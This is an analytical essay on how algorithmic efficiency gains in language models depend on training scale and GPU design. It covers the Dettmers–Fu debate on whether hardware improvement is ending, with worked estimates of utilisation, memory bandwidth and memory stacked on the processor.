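When the gain from a new method depends on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which old method it is compared with. Suppose a company trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year with more compute, without inventing anything new. According to Gundlach and colleagues, its algorithmic efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs. It does not grow at all when measured against an ordinary dense transformer, because they give the mixture-of-experts model a constant gain of 2 over the dense one.

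Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 analysis of the first version of the MIT results, calculates how much algorithmic progress there would have been if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOPs. The gain from 2017 to 2025 would have been 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, a doubling every 13 months instead of every 7. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain would have come from replacing LSTMs with transformers, so progress within transformers at that scale was very slow.

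The MIT paper may understate the role of scale because it uses a constant twofold gain for mixture of experts, which is lower than newer estimates. Forethought cites one paper that estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOPs and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. Although the estimates differ, both papers find that the gain grows with compute.

### Gains with and without large compute

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* sorts algorithms by whether they need scale. Compute-independent methods give similar gains in small and large training runs. Compute-dependent methods help little or even hurt in small runs but help greatly in large ones. The University of Chicago researchers wanted to know whether export controls on chips could stop progress in AI. A country with few chips could still use compute-independent methods.

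They use published results to estimate gains of 20–50× for the transformer and 7–11× for mixture of experts, and classify both as compute-dependent. The transformer estimate relies on Vaswani and colleagues' FLOP totals, which include idle compute. Ho and colleagues estimate the transformer's gain at 7.2×, with a range of 3.3× to 45.7×. The gain depends on the size of the training run, so no single figure applies to all runs.

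The Chicago team also trained two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 and 110 million weights, for 50,000 steps each. They measured how many steps each method needed to match the loss of an unmodified baseline. A gain below 1 means the method was worse than the baseline.

| Method | Classification | Gain, 50 million weights | Gain, 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
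| Rotary position encoding | independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | independent | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three together | independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |

The table supports the classification only weakly. The supposedly independent gains shrank as the model grew, and the combined gain nearly halved. The dependent methods improved with size, but their reported gains never beat the baseline. Those gains also look wrong for the larger model, where both methods ended with a lower loss than the baseline (3.535 and 3.418, against 3.542), which by the paper's definition should give a gain of at least 1. The losses support the classification better than the gains do, but two model sizes that differ by a factor of about two cannot show how a method behaves at 10,000 times the scale.

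### FlashAttention as a test case

FlashAttention does not fit the classification well. It needs about as many FLOPs as standard attention, so its compute-equivalent gain is 1 by definition. But it cut training time in the Chicago experiments, from 106 to 83 minutes for the smaller model and from 484 to 320 minutes for the larger one. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* calls it compute-independent because it helps at every model size tested, though the paper notes that it relies on the memory layout of modern GPUs.

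The roofline model shows how much that layout matters. Standard attention with keys of length 64 does about 32 FLOPs per byte, which limits the share of its peak that each chip can reach:

| GPU | Ridge point, 16-bit (FLOPs per byte) | Ceiling for standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 29 | 100% |
| V100 (2017) | 139 | 23% |
| A100, 80 GB (2020) | 153 | 21% |
| H100 (2022) | 295 | 11% |
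| B200 (2024) | 313 | 10% |

Keeping the table of attention scores out of main memory would have saved space but little time on a P100. On a V100, the same change could have made attention several times as fast. The speedup depends on each chip's ratio of compute to memory bandwidth, not on how many chips a researcher has, so a lab can get nearly all of it with a single A100 but would get little with thousands of P100s.

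The term "compute-independent" covers two kinds of method. Rotary position encoding changes what the model calculates, so its gain in FLOPs is the same on any chip. FlashAttention changes only how the chip carries out the calculation, so its gain varies from chip to chip.

### GPU generations and architecture changes

Lining up NVIDIA's GPUs with major changes in language models gives what looks like a close match.

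| GPU | Main hardware change | Changes to models and algorithms that followed |
|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | HBM, 16-bit arithmetic | transformer, Google's large mixture of experts (2017) |
| V100 (2017) | tensor cores | sparse attention, multi-query attention (2019) |
| A100 (2020) | faster tensor cores, larger cache | larger mixtures of experts (2021), FlashAttention (2022) |
| H100 (2022) | 8-bit arithmetic | Mamba, grouped-query attention (2023), latent attention (2024) |
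| B200 (2024) | 4-bit arithmetic, racks of 72 linked GPUs | Kimi Linear (2025) |
| B300 (2025) | more 4-bit compute | DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 (2026) |

Every generation has an entry, but this is weak evidence. New designs appeared in eight of the ten years from 2017 to 2026, so almost any set of dates would have matched them.

Most of these designs did not need a feature that the latest GPU had just introduced, which weakens the evidence that new GPUs drive changes in architecture. Vaswani and colleagues trained the transformer on P100s, which have no tensor cores. Google's mixture of experts came seven years before the racks that suit it well. FlashAttention exploited a gap between compute and memory bandwidth that had opened with the V100 five years earlier. DeepSeek's 8-bit training on Hopper GPUs is a much clearer case of a new feature changing practice, but it concerns a number format,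 not an architecture.

AI research also influences hardware, as it did with tensor cores. The same investment may also drive progress in both, since money for AI pays for new chips and for researchers who try new model designs.

The MIT results suggest a less direct link. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with total compute, whether that comes from faster chips, more chips or longer runs. The B200 has about 118 times the P100's peak 16-bit compute. Based on the published fits, replacing P100s with the same number of B200s and running them for the same time would increase the transformer's advantage about sixfold, without any new algorithmic idea.

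Faster GPUs account for only a little over a third of that growth in compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.2× a year in the compute of frontier training runs, while Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the peak 16-bit compute of top GPUs grew by about 1.7× a year. Most of the remaining growth came from buying more GPUs and running them for longer.

### Better training data

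Neither experimental study tested training data. Ho and colleagues could not separate better data from better algorithms, so their 22,000-fold gain includes both. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the progress researchers credit to algorithms came from data, though he sees bigger recent changes in architecture, such as DeepSeek's latent attention.

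*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) measured how much newer data and newer model recipes each improved compute efficiency. For each period from 2019 to 2025, the researchers took one published recipe, ranging from GPT-2 to the open model OLMo-2, and one public text collection. They trained combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs and scored the results on ten fairly easy question-answering tests. Newer data gave a 12-fold gain, and newer recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain.

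The researchers describe the two gains as mostly independent because adding the separate effects explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But the combined gain was only 1.57× a year, or about 15-fold over six years, while multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold. As in the MIT experiments, improvements that each look large on their own overlap when combined.

Better data may matter less in large training runs. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering data helps less as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all.

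The same experiment also does not measure what its researchers see as the main benefit of new model designs, making large training runs possible. They say mixture of experts, sparse attention and FlashAttention relieve limits on memory, bandwidth or time. Those limits hardly matter in a short run on a small model, so the methods seem to contribute little there.

### Post-training and inference

Since 2024, much of the improvement in language models has come from post-training, especially reinforcement learning that teaches them to reason before answering. Ho and Berg, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, estimate that the first reasoning models gained as much as they would have from ten times more pre-training compute. These models need more compute to run because they write long answers.

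No one has measured how the gains from reinforcement learning change with scale. Forethought expects them to grow, because a model can learn only if some of its attempts succeed, and small models may succeed too rarely. If so, reasoning training is another idea whose timing depended on hardware, since it became practical only after companies had trained large enough models to start from.

Estimates for inference measure something different from estimates for training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the 2024 training estimate (a halving time of 8 months) with a guess of 4× a year (6 months) by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of 3× a year (7½ months) based on falling prices for using open models. It argues that the agreement is a coincidence, and that prices fell mostly because of distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one.

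Measuring progress in training FLOPs also misses almost all the benefit of methods that save memory bandwidth in decode. In a 2019 test that *Rethinking LLM Advancement* cites, multi-query attention cut decode time per token from 46 microseconds to 3.8. Training time per token barely changed, from 13.2 microseconds to 13.0, so the compute-equivalent gain was about 1.

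## Dettmers and Fu on whether hardware gains are running out

The largest gains from new methods often appear only in large training runs, so further progress depends partly on how long compute keeps growing. Tim Dettmers argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (10 December 2025) that GPUs have essentially stopped improving. Dan Fu replied the same month that developers still waste most of the compute they have.

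Dettmers and Fu both specialise in making models run efficiently. Dettmers, of Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, developed popular methods for running models in short number formats. Fu, of UC San Diego, is one of the inventors of FlashAttention. He also leads kernel development at Together AI, which sells access to GPUs and hosted models. Dettmers concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything people can, will not happen, while Fu concludes that it can happen.

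### Dettmers's argument

Dettmers's hardware argument has four premises:

1. Moving data costs more than arithmetic. A chip must bring distant numbers together before it can combine them. Smaller transistors make arithmetic much cheaper, but they help memory less, because a larger memory has to sit further from the arithmetic units. Processor caches show the effect. The small first-level cache and the larger caches behind it use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because signals travel further.
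2. GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018.
3. Later gains came from features that designers can add only once, such as 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic.
4. Rack-level improvements, such as faster transfer of KV caches between GPUs, still matter, but they will run out in 2026 or 2027.

He combines these with the claim that steady improvement in models needs exponentially more compute. In his account, GPUs used to improve exponentially too, so developers could make steady progress with roughly steady growth in spending. Without better GPUs, spending has to grow exponentially, which he thinks leaves "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling". He does not dispute that larger training runs produce better models.

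### The cost of moving data

The first premise fits the long rise in GPU ridge points. As an example, Dettmers says designers could easily build a chip that performs 10 exaFLOP/s, but its memory could not supply data fast enough to keep up.

Suppose this chip had a Rubin GPU's 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth and multiplied a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix by input vectors in 4-bit numbers. With a bigger batch, the chip uses each read of the weights for more input vectors, but it also has to move the inputs and outputs to and from memory. Even with an unlimited batch, the arithmetic intensity cannot exceed 20,000 FLOPs per byte. The chip could reach at most 440,000 TFLOP/s, or 4.4% of its peak, unless it kept the inputs and outputs in on-chip memory.

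Dettmers writes that memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area, but this is an overstatement for GPUs such as the A100. On-chip memory normally uses six transistors per bit, so the A100's 41 MB shared cache takes about 2 billion of its 54 billion transistors. The smaller memories inside its multiprocessors raise memory's share of the transistors to about 8%. GPU designers could therefore still replace some arithmetic units with on-chip memory, as Cerebras and Groq have done.

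### Performance per dollar since 2018

For the top NVIDIA GPUs, compute per dollar grew by about 37% a year between 2007 and 2025, while bandwidth per dollar grew by only 5.6% a year. An average over 18 years might not show a peak in 2018, so the years since then need to be checked separately.

The V100 of 2017 and the B200 of 2024 both have tensor cores and HBM. From the first to the second, peak 16-bit compute rose 20-fold and memory bandwidth 8.9-fold. If the price of a top GPU rose 22.7% a year, the long-run trend that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, it rose 4.2-fold over those seven years. On that assumption, compute per dollar rose 4.8-fold, or 25% a year, and bandwidth per dollar 2.1-fold, or 11% a year. The compute comparison uses 16-bit arithmetic for both GPUs, so none of the gain came from lower-precision numbers.

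Ownership costs give a similar result. In 2025 a GPU in a GB200 rack cost about 1.6 times as much to own and run as an H100, and it had 2.5 times the 16-bit compute and 2.4 times the bandwidth. Compute and bandwidth per dollar therefore each rose about 1.5-fold in one generation.

The claim of a 2018 peak is more plausible for programs that cannot use tensor cores. The A100 came out three years after the V100, but its general-purpose units were only 1.24 times as fast in 32-bit arithmetic. At the trend rate, the price would have risen 1.85-fold over that time, so compute per dollar would have fallen by a third. This matters more to other scientific software than to neural networks, which do most of their arithmetic on tensor cores.

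The rise in GPU rents in 2026 comes from demand and says little about whether chip designs can improve.

### Features that designers can add only once

Dettmers lists six one-off features. One of them, NVIDIA's Tensor Memory Accelerator, copies data between main memory and a multiprocessor's own memory in the background, so threads can keep computing.

| Feature | First NVIDIA datacenter generation | What remains |
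|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | Pascal (2016) | superseded by shorter formats |
| High-bandwidth memory | Pascal (2016) | more and faster data lines in each version |
| Tensor cores | Volta (2017) | larger tiles, with more reuse of each input |
| 8-bit arithmetic | Hopper (2022) | superseded by 4-bit |
| Tensor Memory Accelerator | Hopper (2022) | little, once loading and computing overlap fully |
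| 4-bit arithmetic | Blackwell (2024) | at most two more halvings |

Three of the six arrived before 2018, so they cannot account for gains after that year. (Dettmers later wrote that an AI model had produced more than 95% of the essay's text from his dictation, which may explain some of the loose chronology.)

The argument is strongest for number formats, which are already close to their limit. Dettmers says that Blackwell's hardware includes his research findings on the best formats for running models, and that anything shorter now trades off memory use against computing speed. In August 2024 he left the field to work on coding agents, partly because he thought research on shorter formats had reached diminishing returns.

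Rubin's lookup tables, which store each weight in about 3 bits, seem to be a trade-off of this kind. They reduce the number of bytes the GPU reads, but the table entries are 8-bit numbers, so the arithmetic is probably no faster than with ordinary 4-bit weights.

High-bandwidth memory has kept improving since NVIDIA introduced it, so it does not belong on the list of one-time gains. The memory bandwidth of NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs has risen from 0.73 TB/s in the P100 to about 22 TB/s in Rubin, a 30-fold gain in ten years.

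Another problem is that a list of one-off changes does not show that progress will end. Chip makers kept Moore's law going with changes they could make only once, such as new insulating materials and transistors with raised channels. The argument holds only if no feature of similar value remains to be added. Dettmers claims this, but he supports it better for arithmetic than for memory.

### Fu's reply and the choice of denominator

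Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025) summarises Fu's reply that leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 4, use only about 20% of peak compute, and that inference often uses less than 10%. He expects the next tenfold gain in performance to come from designing software and hardware together, including 4-bit training. He calls current models a "lagging indicator" because developers trained them on older chips. Fu has a commercial interest in this view, since Together AI sells the kind of optimisation he recommends.

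The 20% figure depends on the number format used for the peak. DeepSeek-V3's training sustained 385 TFLOP/s on each H800, which gives three different utilisation rates:

| Peak used as denominator | H800 peak (TFLOP/s) | FLOP utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 989 | 39% |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 19% |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 3,958 | 10% |

Together AI does not state which peak Fu used, but his figure matches the 8-bit peak. That is reasonable for V3, because DeepSeek ran most of its matrix products in 8 bits. For a model trained in 16 bits, using the 8-bit peak would make the same software look half as efficient. Every new format that raises the peak lowers utilisation measured this way, even if the software and the chip's actual output stay the same.

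### How much unused compute software can recover

NVIDIA's training benchmark reached 43% of the H100's 8-bit peak with Llama 3 405B. Raising a run from 20% to that level would make it about 2.2 times as fast. Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit training on a B200 adds a factor of about 1.4, for a combined gain of roughly threefold. Even well-tuned matrix multiplication reaches only 80–85% of peak, so better utilisation alone could speed up a run at 20% by only about fourfold. A tenfold gain in training would therefore also need faster chips or models that need less arithmetic. DeepSeek-V3 is also a poor example of waste, because some of its idle compute came from the H800's slow links, which software can only partly compensate for.

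Inference has lower utilisation for a different reason. In decode the tensor cores wait for memory, as Dettmers's first premise predicts, so Fu's single-digit figure partly supports Dettmers's argument. Software can only bring the chip closer to the speed its bandwidth allows. The fast TileRT program reached about a third of that speed on B200s, and the KTH team's test with 32 users reached about a quarter, so better software could make these cases at most three to four times faster. Larger gains require a model that reads fewer bytes per token or methods such as speculative decoding.

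SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* attributes most gains in inference performance to software. Its example is AMD's hundredfold speedup on DeepSeek V4-Pro, which took 31 optimisations.

Gains like this are also one-off. Once AMD's engineers have replaced the slow kernels, they cannot get the same hundredfold gain again on that chip and model. New models and chips keep creating inefficiencies to remove, but much of the work recovers performance lost to immature code.

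Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, is more optimistic. In *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI's Real 100x*, an interview published by the investor Sequoia Capital, he argues that many twofold gains in models, kernels and chips can multiply to a 100-fold gain. That would take almost seven independent doublings. In the MIT experiments on training methods, gains that looked separate overlapped heavily when the team combined them, so his 100-fold estimate is probably too high.

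### Models trained on older chips

Fu's second point is easier to confirm. About two years passed between Hopper's 8-bit tensor cores and DeepSeek-V3, and about two years passed between Blackwell's 4-bit arithmetic and Nemotron 3 Ultra.

The first large clusters also take time to build. As of August 2025, no one had completed a very large training run on GB200 racks, so the models Dettmers judged in December 2025 were mostly trained on Hopper or other companies' chips.

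Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on the forum LessWrong, points to a further delay. When a new chip first comes out, a company has too few to serve its main model to all its users. He therefore thinks the first batch is better used for reinforcement learning on the next model, which the company can serve once it has enough of the new chips. Older hardware generates answers more slowly, so fewer reinforcement learning steps fit into a few months.

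Much more compute was still to come after V3. A cluster of 100,000 B200s running at 35% of their 16-bit peak for 54 days, about as long as V3's main training run, would perform 4 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, about 110 times as many as V3 used. It would have 49 times as many chips as V3's cluster, each with only 2.5 times the peak speed, and run at slightly lower utilisation.

The lag therefore supports the view that models can keep improving for some time after chips stop, but it does not show that chips are still improving. It is consistent with Dettmers's forecast, which already allows for one or two more years of scaling.

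### How much racks can still add

The fourth premise is partly right for mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3. Going from eight linked B200s to 72 cuts reading time by almost 9 milliseconds per token. Spreading V3's experts over 256 GPUs, with one expert per layer on each, would save only 1 millisecond more, and the experts' traffic between GPUs would still take 0.8 milliseconds at the rack's NVLink speed.

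NVIDIA has kept its racks at 72 GPUs for three generations, though larger models could still benefit from larger groups. The forecast covers 2027, so it is too early to judge. Rubin racks clearly outperformed GB300 racks in July 2026, but much of that gain came from the chips and their memory.

### Memory on top of the processor

HBM stacks sit beside the processor, so the data lines have to leave through the processor's edges and run several millimetres across the package. Three-dimensional stacking would put the memory directly above or below the processor, so data would travel a much shorter distance through connections spread over the whole face of the chip.

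This could provide far more data lines. Rubin's eight memory stacks have 16,384 lines in total. A processor die of 800 square millimetres with a connection every 10 micrometres has room for 8 million. If only one in 20 carried data, at a modest 1 gigabit per second, the die would receive 50 TB/s. A GPU with two such dies would have 100 TB/s, about 4.5 times Rubin's bandwidth. If that GPU had the same peak compute as Rubin, its 4-bit ridge point would be about 500 FLOPs per byte, compared with about 2,200 for Rubin.

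A 70 GB model could then generate up to 1,400 tokens per second for one user, compared with about 310 on Rubin. Batches would also need far fewer users to keep the tensor cores busy.

Heat is the main obstacle to stacking memory above the processor. DRAM cells lose their charge faster as they warm up, so the chip has to refresh them more often, and a Rubin GPU can draw 2,300 watts. Capacity is another problem. Rubin's memory stacks hold roughly 3 GB per layer on about 110 square millimetres. At that density, matching Rubin's 288 GB above two processor dies would take about seven layers, all of which would have to tolerate the heat.

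AMD has shown that a simpler version works. Since 2022 it has sold processors with 64 MB of extra cache bonded to the chip, and in 2024 it moved the cache underneath the processor cores on a desktop model so heat could escape more easily. The cache uses the same kind of memory cell as other on-chip memory. These cells tolerate heat better than main memory but hold far less per square millimetre.

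Ma and Patterson recommend more research on stacking memory with processors and on processing near memory, which puts some arithmetic units next to the memory so that less data has to travel. They also suggest flash memory with HBM-like bandwidth, which could hold about ten times as much as HBM. Its slow writes would make it better suited to weights, which do not change during decode, than to KV caches.

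Dettmers expects better HBM, cheaper multi-chip packages and better ways of joining chips, but no hardware gains beyond those. The strongest reason to doubt him is the prospect of stacking memory and processor vertically. Unlike a shorter number format, stacking could bring repeated gains, since halving the distance between connections makes room for four times as many. It would improve latency less than bandwidth, because much of the delay comes from reading the memory cells. Rubin still has its HBM beside the processor, so the first benefits would come in a later generation.

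In the January 2026 MAD Podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling?*, Dettmers and Fu discussed their essays. Both expected a wider range of AI hardware and more designs beyond the standard transformer, such as state-space models. Both changes would ease the shortage of memory bandwidth, so the two disagree more about how large the gains will be than about where to look for them.

### The forecast of one or two more years of scaling

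Dettmers forecasts that scaling will end between December 2026 and December 2027, but the economic reasoning has a weak point. Training compute for frontier models grew about 4.2-fold a year, while the compute that a dollar buys grew only about 1.37-fold. Spending must already have been growing about threefold a year, so GPU progress never fully offset the exponential growth in cost. If GPUs stopped improving, the same growth in spending would still triple compute every year. Scaling depends more on how long companies can keep increasing their budgets than on further GPU improvements.

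In *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, Glenn Lockwood (2026) draws on his time as an architect of Microsoft's training clusters to conclude that giant training runs on giant machines are not worth the cost. He says that Microsoft and OpenAI built a huge supercomputer to train the successor to GPT-4, and that the resulting model "wasn't very good". OpenAI withdrew it in July 2025. His account concerns one model, apparently GPT-4.5, and he does not separate the effect of the run's size from other choices that may have hurt the model.

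Language models nevertheless kept improving through 2026, without the plateau that Dettmers suspected in late 2025. That alone does not refute him, because developers can also improve models through better data, architectures and post-training. For example, V4-Flash beat DeepSeek's previous model on most of the company's tests with a third as many active weights. Kimi K3 is better evidence that scaling continued. Dettmers had named its developer, Moonshot, as a company that reaches the frontier without many resources. Moonshot then went from about 32 billion active weights in Kimi K2 to 104 billion in K3.

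Dettmers thinks that research and software could make large clusters a liability. One of his own projects, described in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026), is an example. The project began with 32 GPUs. His team used a large model to generate 7,000 training examples in 19 GPU-days, then used the examples to adapt a smaller model, with 32 billion weights, to a particular codebase. The smaller model matched the larger one on that codebase. The method is cheap partly because another company had already paid to train the larger model.

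Construction plans do not suggest that scaling will stop at the end of 2026. In October, SemiAnalysis counted 60 gigawatts of data centres under construction and expected 50 gigawatts of new capacity in 2027 alone, which could power about 23 million B200s if all of it went to AI. The firm considers 2028 less certain and names a long freeze on permits in Texas as the largest risk to American construction. If growth in compute slows soon after Dettmers's deadline, a shortage of power, permits or money would be a more likely cause than the end of GPU improvements.
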